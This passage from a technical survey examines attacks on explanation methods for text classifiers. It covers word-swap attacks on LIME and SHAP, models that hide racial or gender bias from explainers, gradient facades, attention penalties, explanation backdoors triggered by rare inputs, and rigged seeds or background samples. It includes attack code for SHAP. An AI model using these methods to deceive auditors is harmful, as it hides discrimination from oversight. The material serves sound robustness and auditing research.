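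Fluent replacements can still change the meaning. A language model that predicts a replacement without the original word as input may produce a word that fits the sentence but is not a synonym. Atmakuri and colleagues tried using BERT to generate replacements and rejected it because it often proposed unrelated words. An example in TransformerExplanationAttack has the same problem. The sports headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" refers to the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger and New England's run of victories. The attack changes it to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The sentence similarity is 0.97 and the correlation between the explanations is 0.02. Even an automatic similarity score this high does not guarantee that the meaning survived, and these edits are harder to spot than "newspaper the delete key" because they read well.

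### Misspellings, inflections and deletions

A text's author can also make edits other than synonym swaps. Atmakuri and colleagues compared how four kinds of edit changed integrated gradients explanations, using a RoBERTa classifier and the 872 validation sentences of SST-2. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new attribution scores fell below a threshold.

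| Edit | Example | Average number of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | astounding → astoumding | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | gorgeous → resplendent | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection | A different tense or number of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | Removes the least important words | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The ranking reflects which words each attack targeted as much as how it edited them. The misspelling attack changed the word with the highest positive score, while the deletion attack removed the words with the lowest scores. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that when the top word is misspelled, its score shifts to other words. If RoBERTa no longer treats "astoumding" as praise and relies on the rest of the sentence, the new explanation should differ from the original.

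The paper also mentions different thresholds, 0.6 for misspellings and 0.5 for deletions, so the success rates may not be directly comparable. It has no random control. Random synonyms changed the explanations considerably in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, so part of the 67.1% probably reflects sensitivity to any change of wording.

Misspellings are still a realistic threat, because they are common in real posts and a moderator would not take one as a sign of manipulation. An author could misspell the one word that gives a post away, and the highlights might then move to other words. A simple check is to correct the spelling, explain the text again and compare the two explanations.

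Larger rewrites are harder to test. *Quantifying True Robustness* explains that earlier attacks replaced single words with single words because this greatly shortens the search. One-for-one replacement also makes the explanations easy to compare, since every score in the new one has a counterpart in the old one. *destroR* attacks predictions by rewriting whole sentences, either paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. An author could rewrite a post in the same way to change its explanation, but a tester would need a way to match the words of the two versions before calculating any correlation.

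## Swapping words to change LIME and SHAP explanations

An attack on LIME is meaningful only if it changes the explanation more than a rerun would. It is unclear whether ExplainFooler's did, because Sinha and colleagues used only 500 samples per explanation. Burger and colleagues also object that ExplainFooler could replace the highest-scoring words, which naturally changes the explanation. Their attack, XAIFooler (2023), uses more samples and doesn't replace those words. They ran it on ELI5's TextExplainer with DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and compared the results with reruns on unedited text and with random word swaps.

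### XAIFooler's objective and limits

XAIFooler looks for the edited text whose explanation is least similar to the original one:

$$d_p = \arg\min_{d}\ \text{Sim}_e(e_{d_b},\, e_{d})$$

Here *d_b* is the original text, *d* is an edited version, *e* stands for their explanations, and Sim_e is rank-biased overlap (RBO). An edited text must meet four conditions:

- The classifier gives it the same label as the original.
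- Its meaning, as measured by a similarity score, stays above a fixed floor.
- The attack replaces at most 10% of the words, with a minimum allowance of three.
- The top *k* words of the original explanation still appear in the new one.

The fourth condition rules out trivial successes, such as replacing "pain" with "ache", which would remove "pain" from the list without showing that the explanation is fragile. Burger and colleagues set *k* to 5 for film reviews, 3 for descriptions of symptoms and 2 for tweets.

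The other limits are looser than they look. Three words are more than a quarter of an 11-word tweet, and an appendix to the paper gives the limit as 20% instead of 10%. The search checks meaning only word by word. According to *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, a follow-up from January 2025, researchers generally apply the minimum similarity in meaning for the whole text only after the search, to save time.

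XAIFooler uses the word-swap search from the previous section and ranks words by their effect on the prediction. However, it skips the top *k* words and keeps the replacement that lowers RBO most. Burger and colleagues set RBO's parameter *p* to 0.75, 0.49 and 0.32 for the three kinds of text, which puts 90–95% of the weight on the top *k* words. They used 4,500, 2,500 and 1,500 LIME samples respectively.

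### Results against reruns and random swaps

These are the average results for BERT:

| Texts | Condition | Rank change of top words | Top words kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (top 5) | No attack | 5.66 | 0.83 | 35 |
| | Random swaps | 6.80 | 0.80 | 76 |
| | XAIFooler | 11.44 | 0.72 | 68 |
| Symptoms (top 3) | No attack | 1.65 | 0.85 | 12 |
| | Random swaps | 2.49 | 0.80 | 79 |
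| | XAIFooler | 4.75 | 0.74 | 49 |
| Tweets (top 2) | No attack | 0.55 | 0.87 | 172 |
| | Random swaps | 1.38 | 0.75 | 617 |
| | XAIFooler | 2.10 | 0.71 | 369 |

After XAIFooler attacked a film review, an average of 3.6 of the top five words stayed in the top five, compared with about 4.2 after a rerun and 4.0 after random swaps. On tweets, XAIFooler removed hardly more of the top words than random swaps did, and the difference was 0.01 with DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

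The order of the top words changed more clearly. In film reviews, the average Spearman correlation of the top five words fell to between 0.24 and 0.35 under attack, depending on the classifier, compared with between 0.42 and 0.50 for random swaps.

Across all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, Burger and colleagues report that rank change rose by 128% over the no-attack baseline, while the share of top words kept fell by only 14.6%. Both numbers can be right because rank change has no fixed ceiling. A word that drops from third to eleventh place adds eight to the rank change but counts as only one word lost from the top five. Film reviews also have the longest lists and the largest rank changes, so they dominate the average.

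The percentages also depend on the measure and the baseline. The share of top words kept fell from 0.85 to 0.73, so the share lost rose by 84%, from 0.15 to 0.27. The increase in rank change is 74% when the baseline is random swaps instead of reruns.

One test measured how much each part of the search contributes by replacing parts of it with random choices. The average rank change was 2.67 with no attack and 3.51 with random swaps. It rose to 4.63 when the attack took words in random order but chose the best replacement for each, and to 6.11 when it also chose which words to replace. The order in which the attack took words therefore mattered more here than in the TextExplanationFooler experiments. One likely reason is that this attack could replace a smaller share of the text. An attack that can replace 40% of a text will reach most of the useful words in any order.

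The no-attack baseline may overstate the noise in the attacks. Burger and colleagues also tried a version of XAIFooler guided by the centre of mass. On film reviews with BERT, explanations kept 87% of their top five words after this attack, more than they did in reruns on unedited text. If the sampling noise is the same, explanations should vary at least as much when the text is edited as when it isn't. Perhaps the attack runs shared a random seed, or the baseline also included changes in the sample count.

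A second problem may instead exaggerate the attack's advantage over random swaps. As with ExplainFooler, the paper does not describe running LIME again on the finished text, so the search may have favored swaps whose measured effect was partly sampling noise, whereas random swaps are not chosen by their measured effect.

### Joint pain and hate speech

In Burger and colleagues' main example, a patient describes joint pain and a skin rash that gets worse in winter. The classifier labels this "peptic ulcers". XAIFooler replaces "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The label stays the same, but "joint" falls from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

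Both swaps are good English, and neither changes a symptom. The label looks doubtful, because a rash and joint pain fit a skin disease such as psoriasis better than an ulcer. A doctor might have spotted the error from the original explanation, where "joint" is prominent, but missed it after the swaps.

The size of the change in this example depends heavily on the measure. If the first two words kept their places and the others only moved up to fill the gap, the top three would have a rank change of 8 and an overlap of 0.67. But RBO, at the setting used for symptom descriptions, would still be about 0.93, because it gives third place little weight. The paper does not report how far "joint" moves when LIME is simply run again.

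In a case study on content moderation, Burger and colleagues attacked 300 tweets from a hate-speech dataset. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two, so the attack pushed out 0.44 words per tweet. The edited tweets' similarity to the originals averaged above 0.9. The case study had no control, but in the other tweet dataset, random swaps kept 72–79% of the top two words, so 78% would have been unremarkable there.

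One of the attacked tweets complains about liberals' views on where Israeli Jews should live. The attack replaces "think" with "thinking", a word the tweet already contains. "Thinking" rises from fifth place to first, "liberals" drops to second and "israeli" drops from third to fourth. By default, TextExplainer treats both copies of a word as one feature, so part of the rise may come from adding the scores of both copies. Setting `position_dependent=True` would test this.

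On one mid-range graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX A4000), an attack took 3 to 7 minutes per tweet and 4 to 9 minutes per symptom description, depending on the classifier. LIME accounted for most of this time. Burger and colleagues (2025) estimated 125 days for 1,800 attacks on film reviews, or about 100 minutes each. These times would hardly deter someone disguising a single post, but they are a bigger obstacle for testers, who would need four and a half days to attack 1,000 tweets on BERT.

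### A wider search

XAIFooler never reconsiders a swap, so it can miss combinations that work better. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* compares its greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps several edited texts at once and recombines them:

1. Make ten edited versions of the text with randomly placed swaps.
2. Rank them by how far their explanations differ from the original, and discard the worse half.
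3. Pick two of the remaining texts, cut both at the same random position and exchange everything after it.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are enough new texts, then make further swaps in each.
5. Return to step 2, for up to ten generations.

The comparison covered tweets and symptom descriptions, with 20 texts from each dataset for every combination of nine similarity measures and four thresholds. These are some of the success rates at a threshold of 50%:

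| Measure | Tweets, greedy | Tweets, genetic | Symptoms, greedy | Symptoms, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 45% | 47% | 22% | 50% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 5% | 12% | 13% | 35% |
| Jaccard index | 85% | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| Jaccard, weighted by score | 0% | 6% | 4% | 30% |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted by score | 35% | 48% | 61% | 80% |

On tweets, the differences are two or three texts at most and could be due to chance. The gains on symptom descriptions are larger and appear on four of the five measures. RBO with *p* = 0.5 mainly tests whether the top word changed, so the first row suggests that greedy search misses more than half of the symptom descriptions whose top word an attacker could replace. But the study didn't rerun the explanations on unchanged texts to check how often the top word changes by itself.

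The two searches probably did not run on the same set of texts. With 20 texts, every success rate would be a multiple of 5%, but the genetic search's rates on tweets fit 17 texts, and most of the greedy search's rates on symptom descriptions fit 23.

The genetic search also took about three and a half times as long as the greedy search. A fairer test would give the greedy search the same time, for instance by restarting it with different word orders. The extra time also lets the genetic search examine more candidates, which increases the risk of selecting one that scores well only because of sampling noise.

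The genetic search was meant to find the fewest swaps that change an explanation, but its results are mixed. On symptom descriptions with the weighted Jaccard index, its smallest successful attack at the 50% threshold used three swaps, while the greedy search needed six. For most measures, the two searches replaced a similar average share of words. These averages include only successful attacks, so they are a poor comparison, because the genetic search also succeeded on harder texts.

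A patient's note about headaches illustrates the trade-off. To bring the weighted footrule below 30%, the genetic search replaced four words and the greedy search seven. Both versions read badly, with one beginning "I ai been adopting headaches" and the other having the patient take "agony relievers". The 2025 paper by Burger and colleagues gives LIME's scores for the greedy version. "Headaches" still ranks first with 3.06, and the next word scores 0.27. In the original explanation, the second- to sixth-ranked words score only 0.30 to 0.21, so tiny changes can reorder them. A doctor would probably draw the same conclusion from both explanations.

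Neither search selects for text that reads well. In a note about a rash, the greedy search replaces "knees" with "hips", which changes the symptom, and the genetic search replaces "covered" with "encompassed". In another text, the greedy search swaps "nice" for "good", which reads naturally, while the genetic search changes "hit the two top words" to "strike the two top words".

### Thin evidence on SHAP

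As of October 2026, no published attack appears to use word swaps to change SHAP's explanations of a text classifier. The closest evidence comes from random edits in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), a study of explanations for classifiers that separate ChatGPT's answers from human ones. The study made five edits to each of 305 documents of 50 to 150 words, each time replacing one random token with text from a language model. It kept only edits that left the label unchanged.

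Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the explanations agree on the unchanged parts of the text, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For two detectors based on RoBERTa, SHAP's Partition explainer scored 0.90 and 0.81, and LIME scored 0.48 and 0.44. For a third detector, DetectGPT, SHAP scored 0.08 and LIME 0.27. DetectGPT's own output varies from run to run, so even an exact explainer would give different results each time.

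LIME's low scores are weak evidence that the edits changed its explanations, because its agreement, averaged over the three detectors, was 0.39 after an edit but only 0.14 between reruns on the same document. Schoenegger and colleagues used 1,000 samples, a fifth of LIME's default, so sampling noise probably accounts for much of the disagreement. SHAP's results on the RoBERTa detectors are more informative because both the explainer and the classifier are deterministic. They show that SHAP is stable when one random token changes in a text of about 100 words, whereas XAIFooler may replace ten words in such a text and chooses each one for its effect on the explanation.

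In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues replaced about 20% of the words in film reviews with random WordNet synonyms. They report that a similarity score for SHAP explanations fell by 9–14% for BERT and RoBERTa. But the score compares explanations of different texts with the same label, not explanations of one text before and after the swaps. It was also low before the swaps, at 0.11 for BERT on short reviews. Sakib and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 100 evaluations per text, and Yang and colleagues found almost no agreement between KernelSHAP runs at similar settings. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much swapping words changes a text's SHAP explanation.

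*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses SHAP and several gradient methods to choose words to alter so that the classifier's label changes, rather than its explanation. This worked better than choosing words at random, which is some evidence that the scores identify words that matter to the classifier. The comparison does not test whether the scores are stable.

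### What averaging over subsets would change

In theory, SHAP should resist one weakness of gradient methods. The previous section described a network that returns the larger of two inputs. Swapping the input values 1.01 and 1.00 moved the entire integrated-gradients score from one input to the other. The same swap only changes the Shapley values from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51, because Shapley values depend on the network's outputs and not on its slope.

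The same reasoning gives a limit for text. Let Δ(*S*) be the change that a word swap causes in the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are visible. If the swapped word is hidden, the input is the same before and after the swap, so Δ(*S*) is zero. If Δ(*S*) is never larger than ε for any other subset, then

$$|\phi_j' - \phi_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every word } j$$

The change in the swapped word's score is an average of values of Δ, so it cannot exceed ε. Another word's score can change only through the half of all orders in which the swapped word comes before it. In each of these, the other word's effect can change by at most 2ε, so the average change over all orders is again at most ε. These bounds are derived for exact Shapley values and a replacement that masks to the same tokens as the original word.

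The limit is useful only if ε is small. An attack checks the label only on the full text, which is just one of the subsets. In the toy classifier for "not very good", suppose replacing "good" with a synonym lowers the probability for that word alone from 0.90 to 0.60, and for "very good" from 0.95 to 0.65. The other outputs stay the same, including 0.15 for the full sentence.

| | not | very | good, or its synonym |
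|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values before | −0.433 | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Shapley values after | −0.283 | −0.008 | −0.058 |

The third word's score has changed sign, although the prediction for the full text is identical. An attacker could look for such synonyms by testing how the classifier rates fragments of the text. Confident predictions give an attacker the most scope, since the prediction for the full text can stay near 0.99 while the predictions for fragments change a lot. Shapley values give every subset size equal weight, so about half of each score comes from inputs in which at least half of the other words are hidden.

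### What token grouping would change

The Partition explainer keeps a group whole when it calculates the group's total, so a swap that changes only the outputs for fragments of a phrase cannot change the phrase's total. Totals for longer units should therefore be harder to manipulate than scores for single tokens. *More Than Words* (2021) gives indirect support by comparing explanations from two copies of a classifier trained from different random starting values. Sentence scores were more stable than token scores in 8 of 12 cases. With SHAP on a BERT film-review classifier, the top quarter of sentences was identical for the two copies in 53% of texts.

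Grouping could also make explanations easier to manipulate when the budget is too small to split every group. Suppose an unsplit group of four tokens has a total of +0.40, so each token shows +0.10. If a swap elsewhere makes this group slightly more important than another, the explainer may split it and give one token the full +0.40. A replacement with a different number of tokens could also move the boundaries between groups. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Raising `max_evals` until the explainer has split every group would remove the first effect.

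Cost is not an obstacle to such an attack. For a sentence of about 22 tokens, the Partition explainer needs roughly 320 model runs for an exact result, compared with LIME's 5,000. The 51 explanations estimated for a search over a 20-word sentence would take about 17,000 runs instead of 255,000. The attack code from the previous section works on SHAP if this function replaces `explain`:

```python
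shap_explainer = shap.Explainer(
    shap.models.TransformersPipeline(clf, rescale_to_logits=True),
    shap.maskers.Text(clf.tokenizer))

def explain(words):
    sv = shap_explainer([" ".join(words)], max_evals=2000)
    owner = tokenizer(words, is_split_into_words=True).word_ids()
    scores = np.zeros(len(words))
    for w, s in zip(owner, sv.values[0][:, label]):
        if w is not None:
            scores[w] += s
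    return scores
```

The earlier SHAP example reused the name `model` for a wrapper, so the user has to reload the classifier as `model` before running the attack. The control is again a set of random swaps from the same candidate lists.

The reverse attack, which changes the label but keeps the explanation, is a separate risk. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, point out that neither Shapley values nor LIME is guaranteed to withstand it. They prove a guarantee for their own scores, but only for classifiers that take a majority vote over many randomly masked copies of a text.

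## Altered models and chosen settings

The writer of a text can swap words, the supplier of a classifier can alter the model, and the person who runs the explainer can choose its settings.

### A separate rule for altered inputs

LIME and KernelSHAP query a classifier with altered copies of the input, which differ from real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to hide discrimination. Their model combines a biased rule *f* with a harmless rule ψ:

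$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A detector applies the biased rule to cases it classifies as real and the harmless rule to the rest. To train it, Slack and colleagues altered cases from the training data much as LIME or KernelSHAP would, mixed them with the unaltered cases, and fitted a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on whether a case has been altered. Customers get biased decisions because their cases are real, while the explainer's scores describe the harmless rule because they are based mostly on altered cases.

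The experiments used three tables of data: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The harmless rule used one or two made-up features unrelated to race, or the size of the loan payments relative to income for German Credit. An attack succeeded on a case if race or gender lost first place in the explanation:

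| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP, one harmless feature | Hidden from SHAP, two harmless features | Predictions that match the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the coefficient for the made-up feature went from zero to 0.42. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every held-out case. The models built to fool SHAP did not always match it, probably because the detector misclassified some real cases as altered. On Communities and Crime, the SHAP attack hid race completely but changed a quarter of the decisions it was supposed to preserve. According to the paper's introduction, the explanations flagged the sensitive feature in none of the test cases,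 but in the paper's results SHAP still ranked race first in 16% of the COMPAS cases.

The attack's success depends on the detector's F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the altered cases and raises few false alarms. On COMPAS, LIME was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Changing LIME's kernel width or the number of cases that SHAP used as a background made no difference. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time.

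### Why SHAP is harder to fool, and what changes with text

The Shapley formula shows why SHAP is the harder target. Suppose the detector is perfect, so that the biased rule answers only the full text and the harmless rule answers every masked copy. The difference between the two rules then enters the calculation only when the last word arrives. Each of the *d* words comes last in 1/*d* of the orders, so

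$$\phi_i(e) = \phi_i(\psi) + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{d}$$

The toy classifier rates "not very good" 0.15. A supplier could add a rule that returns 0.15 for masked copies in which "very" is visible and 0.50 for the others. SHAP would assign the whole −0.35 to "very" and zero to "not" and "good". The scores would still add up correctly, so SHAP's built-in check would not reveal the manipulation.

If the harmless rule returned 0.45 instead of 0.15, the two rules would differ by −0.30 on the full sentence, and each word's score would include −0.10 of that difference. The scores would be −0.10 for "not", −0.15 for "very" and −0.10 for "good". In a text of 20 words, even a difference of 0.90 adds only 0.045 to each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. LIME has less protection, because only one of its 5,000 samples is the original text.

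Slack and colleagues did not use text, so their success rates do not apply to BERT. In one respect, the attack should be easier on text, because SHAP's text masker puts a mask token into every altered copy, and real letters or posts hardly ever contain one. The supplier could therefore replace the random forest with a single test for that token. LIME deletes words instead, so a detector would have to notice broken grammar. This is hard when only one or two words are missing, and LIME gives those copies the most weight.

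More recent work treats the weakness as unresolved. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to defeat the attack and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference point. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) still lists, as one of the assumptions behind LIME and SHAP, that a system responds to altered data as it does to real data.

### A second network that swamps the gradients

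Gradient methods use the model's gradients rather than its outputs on masked copies of the text, so a supplier who wants to manipulate the explanations has to change the gradients. The supplier can do this while barely changing the output, because a function with small values can have a steep slope. For example, 0.001 sin(1000*x*) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. Adding it to 0.5*x* changes the output by at most 0.001, but makes the gradient vary between −0.5 and 1.5.

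Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did something similar to BERT. They trained a small second network *g*, which they call a facade, to minimise

$$-\lambda \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H(g)$$

Here *aⱼ* is token *j*'s share of the total absolute gradient × input, and *A* is a set of decoy tokens. *H* is entropy, which is highest when the network gives every label the same probability. The facade therefore learns to have steep gradients on the decoys and to give all labels equal probability. Its class scores are then added to those of the real classifier.

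To hide the facade, Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer. Each token's vector holds BERT's 768 numbers followed by the facade's 256, for a total of 1,024, the same as in the larger version of BERT. Each weight matrix has the two networks' weights in separate blocks, with zeros elsewhere. Shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros makes the blocks harder to see.

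In one set of experiments, the decoy was the first word of the text. The table gives the share of texts in which that word had the highest score, before and after the merger:

| Task | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 8% → 99.5% | 8% → 98% | 2% → 3% | 92.7 → 92.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1% → 98% | 1% → 97% | 0.3% → 2.5% | 90.7 → 90.5 |
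| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 6% → 97% | 6% → 88% | 1% → 3% | 95.9 → 95.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49% | 0.4% → 63% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 77.0 → 77.0 |

Stop words also worked as decoys. On sentiment, the share of texts in which gradient × input ranked a stop word first rose from 14% to 97%. Accuracy fell most on question answering, from 77.0 to 73.4. The merged and original models gave the same label to 99% of the film-review sentences and 98% of the sentence pairs.

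Integrated gradients resisted manipulation because of how its scores add up. When two models are added together, their scores add too. The facade's scores must sum to the difference between its outputs for the text and the baseline, which is close to zero because the facade hardly favours any label. Large positive and negative scores could cancel out, but the results suggest that the facade's scores mostly stayed small.

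The protection is incomplete. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients before merging it with the facade, which increased the facade's relative influence. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 48% of the film-review sentences, with an accuracy of 92.4%. On the sentence pairs, the share was still only 6%.

The test on biographies shows how a supplier might use the method. Wang and colleagues removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make a classifier more likely to rely on gender. They then merged this classifier with the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews. A gender pronoun's average share of the gradient scores fell from 0.017 to 0.006, less than half that of an average token. Under integrated gradients, the pronoun's share rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023. One facade can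 therefore be used with several classifiers, so the attack takes little work to repeat.

Other gradient-based tools also failed. Input reduction repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring token until the prediction changes, and the remaining tokens are supposed to be the important ones. After the merger, the share of stop words among the remaining tokens in film-review sentences rose from 22% to 62%. Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to be unaffected because these methods use only the model's outputs, but they did not run them on the merged models. They also left open whether one model could fool every kind of explainer at once.

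### Training attention away from a word

A supplier can change attention weights more directly, by penalising them during training. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, choose a set of words to hide and add this term to the usual training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{T} m)$$

The vector α holds the attention weights, and *m* is 1 for the words to hide and 0 for the rest, so αᵀ*m* is the total attention on the hidden words. The penalty is 0.69λ if the hidden words receive half of the attention and 0.01λ if they receive 1%. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues averaged the penalty over the attention heads. In a second version, they penalised the head with the most attention on the hidden words, in case an auditor looks at the heads one by one.

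They chose tasks in which the hidden words carry information that the classifier needs. These are the results for BERT with the average penalty and λ = 0.1:

| Task | Hidden words | Accuracy if trained without them | Accuracy, normal → penalised | Attention on them, normal → penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9% → 0.01% |
| Gender of a person in a biography | Gender words | 72.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 80.8% → under 0.001% |
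| Sentiment, with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence added | The whole film review | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.9 | 59.0% → under 0.01% |
| Admission, from a reference letter | Rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7 → 76.2 | 2.6% → under 0.1% |

The sentiment task gives the clearest evidence that the penalised model still uses words it appears to ignore. The Wikipedia sentence doesn't indicate whether the separate film review is positive, yet the model remains 90.9% accurate with almost no attention on the review. The surgeon task gives weaker evidence because the gender words add only about two points of accuracy.

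Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a network can get around the penalty, both in simpler models than BERT. In a model that takes a weighted sum of word vectors, training made the vectors of the hidden words much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. In a recurrent network, information about the hidden words passed to neighbouring words before attention was applied. When the researchers set the attention on the gender words to zero, the recurrent network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while the weighted-sum model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

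Pruthi and colleagues also altered BERT slightly for these experiments, blocking attention between hidden and permitted words in every layer so that only the classification token could attend to both. In an ordinary BERT, other tokens can pick up the gender of a "she" in the first layers, so hiding the word from last-layer attention should be easier in practice.

To test whether the altered weights mislead people, the researchers showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each of three versions of a recurrent network, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. All three versions relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. The students said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with normal attention and none with penalised attention. They rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for normal attention and 2.67 for penalised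 attention.

A third version, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to make its attention as different as possible from the original's, also scored 0% on the gender question. But the students rated its highlights only 1.00, because the highlights usually fell on a single uninformative word. The penalty produces more convincing explanations because it leaves attention on words such as "medicine". Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, although their answers agreed almost perfectly.

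### Explanations that change on a signal

The attacks so far change the explanations of all texts. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, a pattern that only the attacker knows. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* extends this to explanations. Its training loss for each example is

$$(1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \text{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

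where *L*ₗₐᵦₑₗ measures the prediction error, *h* is the explanation, and dsim is its distance from a target explanation *rₓ*. For ordinary examples, the target is the original model's explanation. For examples with the trigger, the attacker chooses the target, and with it one of three attacks:

- The label stays correct, but the explanation shows a fixed pattern.
- The label changes, and the explanation points to an innocent part of the input.
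- The label changes, and the explanation stays as it was.

The experiments in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* used features of Android apps as well as images. For malware, the third attack would be self-defeating, since an app labelled harmless would come with an explanation full of malicious features. The second attack suits malware better, because the analyst sees harmless features next to the harmless label.

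A text version of the attack might use a rare phrase as the trigger. Training on gradient explanations requires second derivatives, which are zero for the ReLU units of many image networks, so the researchers had to substitute a smooth function during training. BERT would not need this substitution because its activation function is already smooth. It is less certain that the attack would preserve BERT's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training language models directly towards misleading gradients noticeably reduced accuracy.

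*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes an image attack by Viering and colleagues that reverses the trigger's usual role. The network's explanations are wrong by default, and the trigger restores the original ones. A supplier could use such a trigger to pass an inspection.

Defences developed for images may not transfer to text. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) builds its defence on batch normalisation, a type of layer that stores averages from training. BERT uses layer normalisation, which stores no such averages. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) study a newer model that matches images with text, but they alter the image rather than the model.

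### Choosing the seed, the mask token or the baseline

The person who runs the explainer can change the explanation by choosing its settings, without altering the model or the text. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) considers a deceiver who may replace the explanation method itself. An auditor who reran the standard library would notice that replacement, but a rerun with the same chosen settings would reproduce the explanation.

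The random seed is the simplest setting to choose. Suppose that a claimant's name appears among LIME's top five words in 80% of runs on a letter. The chance that at least one of 20 runs leaves it out is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The audit department can then report that run with its seed. This works poorly across many letters if they must all share a seed, because the claimant's name would still be in the top five for about 80% of them. KernelSHAP with few samples gives even more explanations to choose from, because its runs agree so little.

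Changing the mask token can also change a score a lot, almost fivefold in SHAP's sentiment example. It is easy to defend using either the tokenizer's standard mask token or "...", which is ordinary punctuation.

The baseline input gives the most direct control. A word that is the same in the baseline and in the text has nothing to explain, so its score is zero in both SHAP and integrated gradients. These are the Shapley values of "not very good" for three baselines:

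| Baseline | not | very | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | −0.433 | −0.008 | +0.092 | −0.35 |
| "good" | −0.75 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.75 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.025 | −0.225 | −0.25 |

If the baseline includes "not", the explanation leaves out the word that decides the prediction and shows "good" as the main reason for a negative label. A team that wants to hide the role of claimants' names could likewise keep the names in its baseline and argue that an insurance letter without a name would be unnatural. Sarpong and Commey hold that no baseline is right in itself. If so, an auditor cannot simply reject the team's baseline, but can ask for a second one.

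An auditor who cannot query a system, such as an online shop's recommendation engine, usually trains a second model to mimic the system's known decisions and explains that model instead. Rawal and colleagues report that the explanations change depending on which second model the auditor chooses. A company could therefore dispute any unfavourable result by proposing a different model.

### A biased background sample

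For tabular data, SHAP usually replaces a hidden value with values from a background sample of real cases and averages the results. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company can choose this sample to hide discrimination. In the paper's scenario, an auditor already knows that a model favours one group and wants to find out whether it uses group membership directly. The company keeps most of its data private and sends the auditor a small sample from each group.

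The score of a feature such as gender is an average over the background cases. Suppose it is −0.30 against half of them and −0.02 against the other half. A random sample gives about −0.16. If only a tenth of the sample comes from the first half, the score shrinks to −0.048. But the auditor might notice that such a sample is unusual, so Laberge and colleagues look for weights ω on the background cases that minimise

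$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\, \Phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\, W(B, B_\omega)$$

Φₛ(*zⱼ*) is the sensitive feature's score against case *zⱼ*, and β is the sign of that score's average before manipulation. The first term therefore pushes the score towards zero. *W* measures how much the model's outputs on the weighted background differ from its outputs on the real one. The company tries several values of λ, runs the auditor's likely statistical tests itself, and keeps only weightings that the tests flag less than 10% of the time.

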